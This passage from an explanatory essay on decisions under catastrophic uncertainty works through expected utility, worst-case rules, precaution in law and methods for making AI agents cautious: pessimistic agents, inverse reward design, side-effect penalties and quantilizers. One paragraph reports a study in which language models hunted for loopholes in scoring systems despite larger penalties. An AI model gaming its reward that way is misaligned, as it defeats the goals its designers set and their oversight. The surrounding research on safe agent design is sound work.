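| Total, certain option | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Total, risky option | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Under either option, each total from one to four deaths has at least a 24% chance. The remaining 4% goes to one death under the certain option and to four deaths under the risky one, so the risky option is worse overall. If the distant planet shouldn't affect our choice, the risky option must also be worse counting only the deaths here. With more columns, the same reasoning shows that a one-in-a-million chance of slightly more than a million deaths is worse than one certain death. We can repeat this for any probability, however small.

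The argument depends on the principles that an option is better if it makes good results more likely and that we can ignore what we can't affect. Kosonen explains that these principles conflict in some cases with infinitely many possible outcomes. A defender can limit the second principle to distant events that are statistically independent of our options. This limited version avoids the known contradiction and still supports the conclusion.

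Letting tiny chances decide can also cost people money. In the St Petersburg game, someone flips a coin until it lands heads, and the prize is 2 if this takes one flip, 4 if it takes two, 8 if it takes three, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected value, so the expected value is infinite. Whatever prize a player wins, they would then pay $100 to swap it for a new game. Knowing this in advance, they would pay $50 to be barred from swapping, even though they could keep the prize for free by choosing not to swap.

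### A worst possible outcome

We can avoid such conclusions within expected utility theory by putting a limit on utility. Kosonen notes that the standard axioms usually require such a limit. Without it, a St Petersburg game with losses instead of prizes would have an expected utility of minus infinity. Any chance of playing it would then be worse than any finite loss, which violates continuity again.

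If no outcome's utility can be more than 10,000 below Hold's, the organisation can ignore Pascal's muggers. With that limit, it should also prefer Launch to Trial whenever q is below about 1 in 1,450, whatever the catastrophe is. The choice of limit therefore raises the same question as the choice of U.

A limit on badness also makes people reckless, in the ordinary sense, when things are already bad. Suppose the first billion deaths use up half the scale, the next billion half of what remains, and so on. Four billion deaths are then 94% of the way to the limit, and eight billion are 99.6%. On this scale, the organisation should prefer a gamble with a 90% chance that all eight billion people die and a 10% chance that nobody does over letting four billion die for certain. Beckstead and Thomas think limits on badness are especially implausible for this reason, and because an extra year of suffering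 doesn't seem to matter less when there has already been a lot of it.

Events that nobody can change would matter too. On the same scale, preventing a billion deaths is worth half as much if a billion people have already died in an unrelated disaster. Wilkinson adapts an old objection from population ethics that we shouldn't need to study ancient Egypt to decide what to do today.

Being unsure whether utility has a limit doesn't help much. Beckstead and Thomas consider someone who also applies expected utility theory to this uncertainty, and who follows the theories they find possible whenever those all agree. This person's utility function is a weighted sum of the theories' utility functions. If even one of those functions is unlimited, so is the sum. Beckstead and Thomas add that this could be a reason to handle moral uncertainty differently.

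### Ignoring small probabilities

Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested treating very small probabilities as zero in 1714. The philosopher Bradley Monton has revived the idea under the name Nicolausian discounting. As Wilkinson reports, one of Monton's arguments is that we only live once. People who maximise expected value do well on average over many gambles, but nobody lives long enough to expect to win a one-in-a-quadrillion gamble. Wilkinson replies that this may be a good reason to ignore tiny probabilities in selfish choices but is a weaker reason in moral ones, because how well the world goes depends on the decisions of many people.

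Ignoring small risks of catastrophe is especially problematic when the risks are repeated. If 100,000 launches each carry an independent 1-in-100,000 risk of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 63%. Pruss (2022) suggests applying the threshold for ignoring a risk to whole policies instead of single decisions, so that a small risk taken often enough is no longer negligible.

The simplest form of the rule also depends on how finely we describe the outcomes. A catastrophe with a probability of 1 in 100 might happen in 2,000 ways, each with a probability of 1 in 200,000. If the threshold is 1 in 100,000, the organisation would ignore them all. Beckstead and Thomas describe a better version called tail discounting, which orders the outcomes from worst to best and ignores those at either end whose combined probability is below the threshold, except to break ties. This version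 counts the 1-in-100 catastrophe however we divide it up.

Tail discounting still gives strange results near the threshold. If the threshold is 1 in 100,000, a 0.99-in-100,000 chance of extinction counts as better than a 1.01-in-100,000 chance of a trivial loss. Very unlikely outcomes can also still determine the choice, because a large enough loss with a probability of 1.1 in 100,000 outweighs any given certain loss. Cibinel (2023), in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, argues that every precise version of the rule either still lets tiny chances determine the choice or produces circular preferences.

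The philosopher Nicholas Smith defends discounting very small probabilities on the grounds that nobody can calculate probabilities exactly, so a reasonable rule must allow a margin of error around zero. Wilkinson objects that a rule with such a margin would need a margin of error too. If we may ignore anything below 1 in 100,000, we may also ignore anything below 2 in 100,000, then 3 in 100,000, and eventually every probability.

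### Chichilnisky's axioms

The economist Graciela Chichilnisky thinks expected utility gives rare catastrophes too little weight. If utility is bounded and one option is better than another, changing what happens in sufficiently improbable events can't alter the ranking. Chichilnisky calls this insensitivity to rare events and proposes three axioms that exclude it. The ranking must be continuous and linear in utilities, sensitive to rare events, and sensitive to frequent events. Expected utility fails the second axiom, and ranking options only by their worst case fails the third.

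Chichilnisky proved that any ranking that satisfies all three axioms has the form

value = (1 − w) × expected utility + w × R,

where w is between 0 and 1 and R depends only on what happens in events of vanishingly small probability. For example, R could be the level that losses approach as events become rarer and rarer.

In the earlier fat-tail table, Launch was worth 6.90 when the tail exponent was 2 and the worst possible loss was 100,000. If R is −100,000 and w is 0.001, Launch's value falls to about −93. Trial's value hardly changes, so Trial becomes the best option.

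The axioms don't determine w, so the organisation would have to choose it without evidence. If Hold and Trial could also lead to the same catastrophe by some extremely unlikely route, R would be the same for all three options and would no longer affect the choice.

### Risks of 0.1% to 10%

Estimates of the risk of a catastrophe from AI are often between 0.1% and 10%. At 0.1%, Trial is better than Launch if U is above 6,898. At 10%, U only has to be above 67, which is less than the known failure's loss of 100. An organisation facing such risks can decide against launching without relying on tiny probabilities or astronomical stakes. A limit on utility would change its decision only if the limit were less than a few thousand below Hold.

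Reasonable thresholds for ignoring probabilities are also far below this range. In the interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, Kosonen argues that even people who ignore tiny probabilities should care about the long-term future, because the risk of an existential catastrophe in the next century is too high to ignore. Feeling that a risk is negligible is poor evidence that it falls below such a threshold. Wilkinson cites one study in which many people considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than a risk-free one, and another in which people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss.

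Infinite and lexical disutilities matter however small the probability of catastrophe. Suppose the catastrophe has a 1% chance under Launch and a 0.9% chance under Hold. If its disutility U is finite, Launch is better as long as U is below about 8,800. Under a lexical ranking, Hold is better however large the benefits of launching.

The disputes about small probabilities matter when a system is much safer or when one person has only a small influence. If q is 1 in a million and U is 80 million, the figure for everyone alive now, the expected loss is 80 and the organisation should not launch. If it ignored probabilities below 1 in 100,000, it would launch.

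A single employee or donor might change the risk of catastrophe by only one in a million. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* describes a mugger who needs no magical powers, because ordinary actions have a tiny chance of affecting humanity's long-term future. But if a thousand people each reduce the risk by one in a million, together they reduce it by 0.1 percentage points. Whether their efforts are too unlikely to matter then depends on whether we apply the threshold for ignoring small probabilities to each person or to the whole group.

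## When should a worst-case rule replace ordinary risk management?

The organisation got its figure of 1 in 1,000 for the hidden catastrophe by multiplying two guesses. To reflect how little it knows, it could instead use a range of probabilities, or no probability at all. It would then need a different rule for choosing, which could change the decision even if everyone still agreed how bad the catastrophe would be.

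### Three rules, three decisions

Suppose everyone in the organisation accepts that U is 5,000. They also accept that q, the probability of an unforeseen failure, could be anything from 0 to 0.01, with 0.001 as the best single estimate. They disagree only about which rule to follow:

- Expected utility, as before, uses the best estimate of q.
- Maxmin expected utility works out each option's expected utility for every q in the range, keeps the lowest figure, and picks the option whose lowest figure is highest.
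- Maximin ignores probabilities and picks the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad.

| Rule | Launch | Trial | Hold | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, q = 0.001 | 3.89 | 1.99 | 0 | Launch |
| Maxmin expected utility, q from 0 to 0.01 | −41.2 | 1.93 | 0 | Trial |
| Maximin | −5,000 | −5 | 0 | Hold |

Launch is worth least at the top of the range, where its value is 0.99 × 8.9 − 0.01 × 5,000 = −41.2. It is better than Trial when q is below about 1 in 725. So if the organisation could rule out values of q above 1 in 1,000, it would choose Launch under maxmin expected utility too.

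The choice of 0.001 as the best estimate also matters. Someone who maximised expected utility but treated every q from 0 to 0.01 as equally likely would use the average, 0.005, and choose Trial. But as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein points out in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024), people who know nothing about the probabilities have no reason to think they are equal.

### The argument for maxmin expected utility

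Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, start from a version of Ellsberg's experiment with two urns of 100 balls. Urn A holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and urn B holds red and black balls in unknown proportions. People can win $100 by correctly betting on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn. They usually prefer either bet on urn A to either bet on urn B. As with the oil trader's bets, no single probability can explain this preference.

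In Gilboa and Schmeidler's explanation, people have a set of probabilities in mind and judge each bet by its lowest expected utility. If the chance of red in urn B could be anything from 30% to 70%, a bet on either color could be worth as little as $30, while either bet on urn A is worth $50.

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on in urn B. Their chance of winning is exactly one half, whatever the urn contains. Tossing the coin has turned two bets worth $30 each into one worth $50. This violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence condition, which implies that a mixture of two equally good bets is exactly as good as either of them.

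Gilboa and Schmeidler replace independence with two weaker conditions. Certainty-independence means that mixing each of two options with the same sure result, in the same proportion, never reverses their ranking. Uncertainty aversion means that a mixture of two equally good options is at least as good as either. They keep completeness, transitivity and continuity, and add that an option whose result is at least as good in every situation is at least as good overall. They prove that people meet all these conditions exactly when they rank options by their lowest expected utility over some set of probabilities. Because of continuity, no catastrophe gets infinite weight, and a low enough upper limit on q always makes Launch acceptable.

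The theorem shows that a cautious person can be consistent, but it doesn't show that everyone should be cautious. It also derives the set of probabilities from the person's choices, so the organisation can't use it to decide whether its range should stop at 0.01 or at 0.001. Hedging plays no part in the launch example, because the same value of q is worst for both Launch and Trial. Maxmin expected utility therefore gives the same answer as ordinary expected utility with q set to 0.01, and a critic could say that the organisation is simply exaggerating the risk.

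### Softer rules

*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* gives two separate reasons for paying extra attention to bad outcomes. One is ambiguity aversion, the view that people who can't assign precise probabilities should decide as if the probabilities were unfavourable. The other is risk avoidance, the view that worse outcomes deserve extra weight whether or not people can assign precise probabilities. Each reason supports rules less extreme than maximin.

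In *Catastrophic uncertainty and regulatory impact analysis*, a paper for the Institute for Law and AI, Farber (2022) reviews several rules based on ambiguity aversion. The simplest, α-maxmin, gives a weight of α to an option's lowest expected utility and 1 − α to its highest. Launch is then worth 8.9 − 50.1α and Trial 2 − 0.07α, so Trial is better if α is above about 0.14. Farber likes this rule because officials only have to decide what the best and worst plausible cases are and how pessimistic to be. Politicians and the public can understand these questions and argue about the answers. However, the rule gives no weight to anything between the two extremes.

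A rule by Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji does use the cases between the extremes, but it needs a probability for each model. Suppose the organisation gives a 90% chance that q is 0 and a 10% chance that it is 0.01, so q averages 0.001. The rule scores each model's expected utility x as −e^(−x/50), averages the scores using these probabilities, and converts the average back into a utility. An extra unit of loss then counts 2.7 times as much under the bad model as under the good one. This lowers Launch's value from 3.89 to 0.95, below Trial's. As Farber notes, the method works best when people know all the possible models and are unsure only which is right.

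Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, defends risk avoidance even when the probabilities are known. Buchak starts with an option's worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well. If r(p) = p, this is expected utility. If r(p) = p², the worse half of the possibilities gets three times as much weight as the better half, and Launch is worth

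−5,000 + 0.999² × 4,900 + 0.989² × 110 = −2.2.

Trial is worth 1.99, so the organisation should choose it even if it is certain that q is 0.001.

Buchak thinks people can reasonably differ in how they weigh worse outcomes, but that when a decision affects others and we don't know their attitude to risk, we should assume the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. For example, a car pool driver who finds the seatbelts broken needs the passengers' permission to drive anyway, but not to repair them and arrive late. Buchak admits to having no explanation for this asymmetry.

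In Buchak's climate example, unrestricted emissions give future people a 5% chance of a utility of −10,000 and otherwise 500, while restrictions give them a 1% chance of −10,000 and otherwise 0. Unrestricted emissions have the higher expected utility, at −25 compared with −100 for restrictions. With the risk function r(p) = p^2.5, which is close to what Buchak tentatively considers the most cautious reasonable attitude, restrictions rank higher, at −248 compared with −764 for unrestricted emissions.

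In the launch example, the same attitude to risk lowers the U at which Trial becomes better than Launch from 6,898 to about 2,110, a factor of just over three. Raising q from 0.001 to 0.01 lowers this threshold by a factor of ten. If the organisation's range for q is this wide, its uncertainty about q matters more than its attitude to risk. Buchak rejects maximin as unreasonable because it gives no weight to the chance of a good outcome.

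### Looking for an option that rarely does badly

Robust decision-making is a way of finding options that do tolerably well under many assumptions. Farber describes a version from the research organisation RAND, in which analysts run a computer model with hundreds or thousands of sets of assumptions. They look for the conditions under which each policy fails, redesign the policy to cope with them, and run the model again.

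The organisation could do this on a small scale by letting q vary from 0 to 0.01 and U from 1,000 to 100,000. Trial is never more than 6.9 below the best option, whereas Launch can be 993 below it. Launch does worse than Trial roughly when q × U is above 6.9. The engineers could therefore aim to redesign Launch so that no failure caused a loss of more than 500, which would make it better than Trial over the whole range of q. Even at q = 0.01, Launch would be worth 3.8, compared with 1.9 for Trial.

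The result still depends on which assumptions the analysts vary, and no run includes a hazard that the model omits. A cruder alternative is to set a maximum probability for certain bad outcomes and choose the best option that stays within that limit. A limit of 1 in 10,000 would exclude Launch at the organisation's best estimate of the probability, whatever the value of U. Farber warns that the validity of such minimum standards is controversial.

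### The precautionary principle in law

Lawmakers have tried to require caution through the precautionary principle, which appears in some form in at least 14 international documents, though the versions differ greatly in strength. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. This removes an excuse for doing nothing but doesn't require any particular action. The United Nations World Charter for Nature of 1982 is stricter and suggests that activities should not go ahead if people don't fully understand their possible harms. The Wingspread Declaration, which a group of scientists, officials and activists issued in 1998, puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

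Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, accepts that it can make sense to pay for protection against a small chance of disaster. He objects to strong versions of the precautionary principle because they forbid every option, including doing nothing, since every option carries some risk to health or the environment. Banning genetically modified crops, for instance, avoids any harm the crops might do but could deprive very poor people of cheap food.

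Sunstein thinks strong precaution seems to give guidance only because people overlook some risks. They mind losses more than missed gains, they assume nature is benign, and they worry most about hazards that come easily to mind. They also tend to neglect probabilities and the side effects of regulation.

This is a good objection to a rule that forbids any action that could cause harm. Under such a rule, the organisation could not even run Trial, and it could not hold either if holding also carried a risk. The objection is weaker against rules that compare how bad the possible harms are. Maximin ranks an option whose worst loss is 5 above one whose worst loss is 5,000, and it cannot choose between the options only if the worst outcome is the same under all of them.

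### When is maximin reasonable?

The philosopher John Rawls gave three conditions under which it makes sense to choose by the worst outcome:

- People have no reliable probabilities.
- They care little about what they could gain beyond the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The other options could lead to outcomes they can hardly accept.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner turned these conditions into a version of the precautionary principle. In an example that Sunstein quotes, you either get $100 or get shot if you choose the first option, and you either get $50 or get a slap on the wrist if you choose the second. If you know nothing about the probabilities, the second option seems clearly better, since an extra $50 isn't worth the risk of being shot. Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic, so that people don't have to guard against every disaster they can imagine.

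Gardiner thought climate change and genetically modified crops both met the conditions. Sunstein replies that stabilising the climate could cost a great deal, so people can't be indifferent to what they would give up. He also thinks the example of modified crops is now badly out of date. Judging whether a threat is realistic and the gains are small requires evidence, which can change.

In *Maximin* (2020), Sunstein calls the maximin rule "a terrible idea" for regulation in general but attractive in four situations. In the first two, the worst case is fairly likely or so terrible that preventing it may pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, so maximizing expected utility would lead to the same choice. In the third, the distribution of outcomes has a fat tail. The fourth is Knightian uncertainty, in which people can list the outcomes but can't assign probabilities to them. In *Averting Catastrophe*,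 Sunstein argues that maximin may be necessary if officials lack important information and the worst case is disastrous enough.

Sunstein's 2024 paper proposes asking, in such cases, how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes and how much we lose by avoiding it. Suppose a new technology could bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or lose $10 million, with unknown probabilities. A regulator following maximin would ban it to avoid a small loss. Sunstein also imagines a society facing 1,000 possible catastrophes of unknown probability, each expensive to prevent. If it followed maximin, it might spend everything on the first few and have nothing left for serious hazards with a 90% chance of happening.

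In the launch example, choosing Trial over Launch gives up at most 8 units of utility and reduces the worst loss by 4,995. Rawls's conditions for maximin therefore seem to hold, provided that the people affected can do without the larger benefit, which they couldn't if Launch were a treatment for a fatal disease. Choosing Hold over Trial gives up 2 units to avoid a loss of 5. That loss is hardly unacceptable, so the conditions don't hold here, and the organisation has no special reason to prefer Hold. Grant and Quiggin's weaker precautionary principle also allows Trial.

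These comparisons still require a value for U, and Sunstein accepts that his approach works only if people can judge roughly how much worse one outcome is than another. An organisation that makes a decision without probabilities still has to work out how bad the catastrophe would be.

### What regulators do

US agencies follow Circular A-4, the White House Office of Management and Budget's guidance on weighing the costs and benefits of regulations. If an agency can't assign probabilities, the 2003 version suggests that it present several plausible scenarios, with any evidence about which is most likely, and consider doing more research first. Farber criticises that version for not explaining how to construct the scenarios or what to do with the results. He wants agencies to use tools such as α-maxmin and robust decision-making, and to explain their choice.

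In *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis*, another paper for the Institute for Law and AI, Phillips-Robins (2022) is more worried that agencies ignore catastrophes altogether. Some agencies disregard any risk below a fixed probability, and the Supreme Court has sometimes allowed agencies to treat small, uncertain risks of disaster as zero. Phillips-Robins would keep cost-benefit analysis but require agencies to give a separate argument in words whenever the result depends on a tiny chance of an enormous loss. Agencies would also report each year on the catastrophic risks in their area.

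The Office of Management and Budget revised the circular in November 2023. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (Febrizio, Hay and Xie, 2025) reports that the new version encouraged agencies to test regulations through pilot projects if they had enough time and money, much as the organisation could test its system with Trial. The office withdrew the new version in February 2025 and brought back the 2003 one, so Farber's criticisms apply again.

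### The case for keeping expected utility

Phillips-Robins argues that policymakers can't avoid probabilities, because every choice is a bet. People who say they can't estimate the chance of an attack on the subway still take the subway, which shows they think the chance is small. Likewise, anyone who values the outcomes as the organisation does and chooses Trial over Launch acts as if q were above 1 in 725.

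Sunstein replies that we could also infer probabilities from his two Labradors' choices, yet the dogs can still face situations where nobody knows the real probabilities. The inference is also imprecise. Choosing Trial is consistent with a q of 1 in 700 or 1 in 7, so the organisation can't learn from its own choices which figure to believe.

A stronger argument for expected utility is that it already leads to caution if the catastrophe is bad enough. With the earlier U of 80 million for everyone alive, the organisation doesn't need a special rule to reject Launch. Expected utility and maxmin expected utility give different answers only if U is between 688 and 6,898, the thresholds for a q of 0.01 and 0.001. Launch is better under both rules if U is smaller, and Trial is better under both if U is larger.

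A supporter of maxmin expected utility could answer that the organisation might underestimate U, or choose a convenient q from its range. Using the top of the range prevents a convenient choice of q, as long as someone without an interest in launching sets the range. It doesn't fully protect against underestimating U, because an organisation that put U at 500 would launch under either rule.

Critics also object that worst-case rules ignore evidence. Phillips-Robins imagines a drug that would probably save thousands of lives over ten years but has a 0.001% chance of a serious long-term side effect that the trials missed. If 5 million people took the drug, and the side effect would harm all of them if it existed, the expected number harmed would be 50. Maximin still rejects the drug, and further trials make no difference unless they rule out the side effect completely.

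Maxmin expected utility is less vulnerable to this objection. If the chance of the side effect could be as high as 0.01%, the expected number harmed would be at most 500, so the rule would approve the drug if the harm to each person was no worse than death. In the launch example, tests that lowered the top of the range from 0.01 to 0.001 would change the choice from Trial to Launch. But evidence that made 0.01 very unlikely without ruling it out would not change the choice. The organisation could use Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji's rule, or ordinary expected utility, to account for such evidence.

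Phillips-Robins raises a related objection to Gardiner's requirement that a threat be realistic, arguing that deciding which threats are realistic takes numbers, and that anyone who has the numbers might as well do a full cost-benefit analysis. But a limit is often easier to defend than a precise estimate. The organisation may have good reasons to think that q could be above 1 in 725 without knowing whether 1 in 500 or 1 in 100 is closer to the truth.

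Delay can also be catastrophic. Research on new pathogens might cause a pandemic or help to stop one, and Phillips-Robins makes the same point about AI, which might cure terrible diseases or destroy humanity. In such cases, maximin may give no way to choose between the options, because the worst outcome is possible under all of them.

Suppose that a different catastrophe, also with a disutility of 5,000, has a probability between 0 and 0.02, and that only a full launch would prevent it. The lowest expected utilities are then −41 for Launch, −98 for Trial and −100 for Hold, so Launch is best under maxmin expected utility. Trial would be best again if the upper bound on that probability were below about 0.0086, for example 0.005. The organisation therefore needs evidence about the danger of waiting as well as the danger of launching.

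The case for launching also requires evidence that launching would remove the danger. A competitor with an unsafe system is a reason to launch only if launching would stop the competitor. Otherwise the risk from the competitor is the same under every option, and Trial is still the best choice under maxmin expected utility.

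## How can an AI system be made cautious about harms its designers did not foresee?

Designers face a similar problem when an AI system, rather than a person, chooses between options like Launch, Trial and Hold. In reinforcement learning, a system called an agent learns which actions bring the most reward, a number its designers chose to represent what they want. The agent's rule for picking actions is its policy. The designers can subtract 100 from the reward for the known failure, but they can't write a penalty for a harm nobody has described.

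Larger penalties for known harms don't make a system cautious about unforeseen ones. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026), language models searched for loopholes in scoring systems that, for example, deducted 100 points for a suspended account. The researchers multiplied the penalties by factors from 0 to 20 and also tried training methods that discourage drastic changes in behaviour. These measures narrowed or slowed the search for loopholes but did not fundamentally change what the models were maximising.

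### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer’s curse*, showed that if we pick the option with the highest estimated value, we should expect it to be worth less than its estimate, even if the estimates are right on average. Some estimates are too high by chance, and those options are the most likely to win. Suppose every option is really worth 0, and the estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 5. The winner's estimate then depends on how many options we compare:

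| Number of options | Average estimate of the winner |
|---|---|
| 3 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 7.7 |
| 100 | 12.5 |
| 1,000 | 16.2 |

A more capable agent can compare more options, so it tends to overestimate its top choice by more. It also tends to pick unfamiliar options, because its estimates of their value are less accurate. Suppose 100 options are all worth the same, and the agent's estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 1 for the 50 familiar options and 5 for the 50 unfamiliar ones. The option with the highest estimate will almost always be unfamiliar.

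According to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post about the origin of the term, Smith and Winkler use hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which moves each estimate towards the typical value for such options. For example, if true values and errors both have a standard deviation of 5, we should halve every estimate's distance from the average. This removes the bias if the assumptions about typical values are right. But an agent that averages over ten models of Launch will still overestimate its value if all ten omit the catastrophe.

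### A pessimistic agent

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) defines an agent that judges a policy by its worst plausible result instead of its average result. At each step the agent takes an action, then receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. It has a list of world-models, possibly infinite, each of which gives probabilities for the next observation and reward based on everything that has happened so far. The agent gives every model a starting weight and updates the weights by Bayes' rule, so models that predict well gain weight.

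The agent then ranks the models by weight and keeps the most probable ones until their combined weight exceeds a number β, between 0 and 1. It follows the policy

π = argmax over policies of [ min over kept models of V(policy, model) ],

where V is the expected reward, with later rewards discounted. This is maxmin expected utility, with β determining the set of probabilities.

In the launch example, the organisation gave a weight of 0.9 to its model being complete, 0.099 to the model missing something harmless and 0.001 to it missing the catastrophe. An agent with a β of 0.99 would keep the first two possibilities and launch, while one with a β of 0.9995 would keep all three. The worst cases would then be −U for Launch, −5 for Trial and 0 for Hold, so the agent would hold, whether U was 1,000 or 80 million. The designers no longer need to know U, but they have to decide how improbable a model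 must be before the agent may ignore it.

A very pessimistic agent would rarely try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter let it hand a decision to a mentor, a person or policy the designers trust. To decide whether to ask, the agent randomly picks one world-model and one guess about the mentor's policy, according to their weights, and calculates how much reward the mentor would get if both were correct. The mentor chooses the action if this reward exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, or if that worst-case value is 0.

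Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least about as well as the mentor, and that the probability that it asks the mentor falls towards zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor, as in their example where a mentor flips a fair coin to choose heads or tails, although heads earns a reward of 1 and tails only ½. However high β is, the agent learns to choose heads more than half the time.

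### The guarantee against unprecedented events

Cohen and Hutter's main safety theorem concerns any event E that has not happened yet. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c × w).

Here w is the starting weight of the true world-model, and c is the relative weight of a doomsday version of that model, which is identical until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever.

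The two versions make the same predictions until E happens, so the ratio of their weights stays at c until then. As long as the agent keeps the doomsday version, any policy that causes E has a worst-case value of 0. The agent will choose a policy with a positive worst-case value if there is one and ask the mentor if there isn't. The agent can drop the doomsday version only if the true model loses most of its weight, which is unlikely. For example, the chance that the true model's weight ever falls to a hundredth of its starting value is at most 1 in 100.

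The designers don't have to describe E, or even be able to recognise it, but they need a β very close to 1. If c and w are both 1 in 1,000, being 99% sure that the agent won't cause E requires a β of 0.99999999. Letting the mentor act alone at first can help, because the agent learns about the world by watching. If this brings w close to 1, a β of 0.99999 is enough.

The theorem requires the agent's list of world-models to include both the true model and the doomsday version. Cohen and Hutter ensure this by including every model a computer could run within some limit on time and memory, and by considering only events a computer could detect within a similar limit. The proofs about performance also assume that the agent's guesses about the mentor include the mentor's real policy, and that real rewards never fall below some small positive number. The mentor must not cause E, because the guarantee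 for E ends once E has happened.

The theorem also applies to good events. An agent pessimistic enough to avoid causing a new kind of disaster may also avoid curing a disease unless the mentor has cured it before.

The main practical obstacle is computation, because the agent has to update an enormous list of models and plan against the worst of them at every step. Cohen and Hutter say this is feasible only for very simple lists. The performance results also apply only in the limit, and designers can't use them to predict how long the agent will need the mentor.

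Worst-case planning is much easier in simpler settings. Badings and colleagues describe models in which the probability that an action leads to a given situation is known only to lie within some interval. If the intervals for different actions and situations are independent, a computer can efficiently find the policy with the best worst-case outcome. Cohen and Hutter object that such methods need approximate probabilities for every situation, including the failures the agent is supposed to avoid. An agent could learn the probabilities for those failures only by experiencing them.

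*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies a simpler kind of pessimism to language models. A common way to improve a model's answers is to generate several and pick the one that a learned scoring model rates highest. The scores may be accurate only for typical answers, so the paper's method subtracts a penalty from uncertain scores. This method is practical but lacks Cohen and Hutter's guarantee.

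### Treating the written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a reward function as evidence about what its designer wants, not necessarily a complete description of it. In the paper's example, Alice designs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She doesn't think of lava, so a robot that takes her reward function literally may drive straight through any lava it meets.

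In inverse reward design, the robot infers which true goals could have led Alice to write this reward function for the places she had in mind. It treats a goal as more probable if her reward function would serve that goal well in those places. None of them contained lava, so a goal that penalises lava fits her choice as well as one that ignores it. The robot therefore can't be sure how bad lava is, and it picks a route that does well even under whichever probable goal rates that route lowest.

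The researchers tested this on grid maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. The robot reliably avoided the lava when it could identify each type of terrain directly, and still avoided it when it had only 50 raw sensor readings and no indicator for lava. It did worse when a classifier had sorted all terrain into dirt, grass or target, because it had to infer the possible goals from the classifier's output, which is not a simple weighted sum of the raw readings.

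The main weakness is that the robot avoids everything unfamiliar, even what Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call "a giant pot of gold". They expected follow-up questions to the designer to be the key to solving this. They also assumed that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, which may not hold outside simple maps.

Worst cases under different goals can't be compared directly, because each goal's zero is arbitrary. Suppose one goal gives route A a value of 10 and route B a value of 4, while another gives A 1 and B 3. The worst cases are 1 for A and 3 for B, so the robot takes B. Adding 10 to both values under the second goal doesn't change which route is better under that goal, but the worst cases become 10 for A and 4 for B, so the robot takes A. The researchers therefore had to measure every goal from a common reference point. When that point is the robot's starting position,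 the robot tends to stay put when it is unsure. Using the typical behaviour from training as the reference point worked best in their tests, probably because the test maps were so similar to the training maps.

*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), a follow-up, describes the cautious policy as one that seeks states whose reward varies little between the probable goals. It lists worst-case planning and comparison with a baseline as ways to find such a policy, so the policy still depends on which method is chosen.

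### Penalties for side effects

Designers who can't list every harm could penalise large changes in general. Relative reachability, for example, penalises an agent for making desirable states harder to reach. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, explain a more general method called attainable utility preservation, which Alex Turner and colleagues introduced in 2020. The designers choose a set of auxiliary goals and a baseline action, such as doing nothing. The agent then maximises

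reward − λ × (total change in how well it could achieve the auxiliary goals) / (how well it could achieve them after the baseline action).

The idea is that an action with large effects on many goals probably also affects the things people care about. The formula counts gains as well as losses, which helps remove the agent's incentive to protect or manipulate particular abilities.

Suppose the launch organisation's system has two auxiliary goals, and Hold would let it achieve 10 on each. Launch would change these figures to 4 and 18, a total change of 14, while Trial would change them to 9.5 and 10.5, a total change of 1. The penalty is the total change divided by 20 and multiplied by λ, so Launch is worth 8.9 − 0.7λ and Trial is worth 2 − 0.05λ. The system chooses Launch if λ is below about 10.6, Trial if λ is between 10.6 and 40, and Hold if λ is higher.

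Overman and Bayati point out that the original method offers no principled way to choose λ and no guarantee about how often harm will occur. It also requires the agent to work out the best it could do on every auxiliary goal. Their version replaces the auxiliary goals with scores from several overseers and raises λ after each bad outcome, which keeps the long-run rate of bad outcomes near a chosen target. This helps with frequent, small harms, but a catastrophe would happen before λ could adjust.

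The penalty can cover a harm the designers didn't foresee only if the agent foresees the harm's effects. If the agent's model leaves out the catastrophe, the agent will calculate the same auxiliary values as if launching were safe.

### Sampling from good actions

A quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, limits how hard the agent searches for the best action. The designers choose a base distribution, such as the mix of actions a careful employee might take. The quantilizer ranks these actions by estimated value and picks one at random from the top fraction f, weighting each action by its base probability.

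A quantilizer ranks the actions in a base distribution by estimated utility and samples from the top fraction f, so no action can become more than 1/f times as likely as it was under the base distribution. Suppose the base distribution is the actions an employee might take, 1 in 100,000 of these would lead to a catastrophe with a disutility of 5,000, and the agent's estimates wrongly rate those actions highest. An agent that picks the highest-rated action would certainly cause the catastrophe. A quantilizer that samples from the top 1% would cause it with probability at most 1 in 1,000, for an expected loss of at most 5.

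The designers don't need to know which actions are dangerous, only that the base distribution is safe. However, the agent gives up the best actions along with the dangerous ones. The protection also weakens as the agent makes more choices, because small risks add up.

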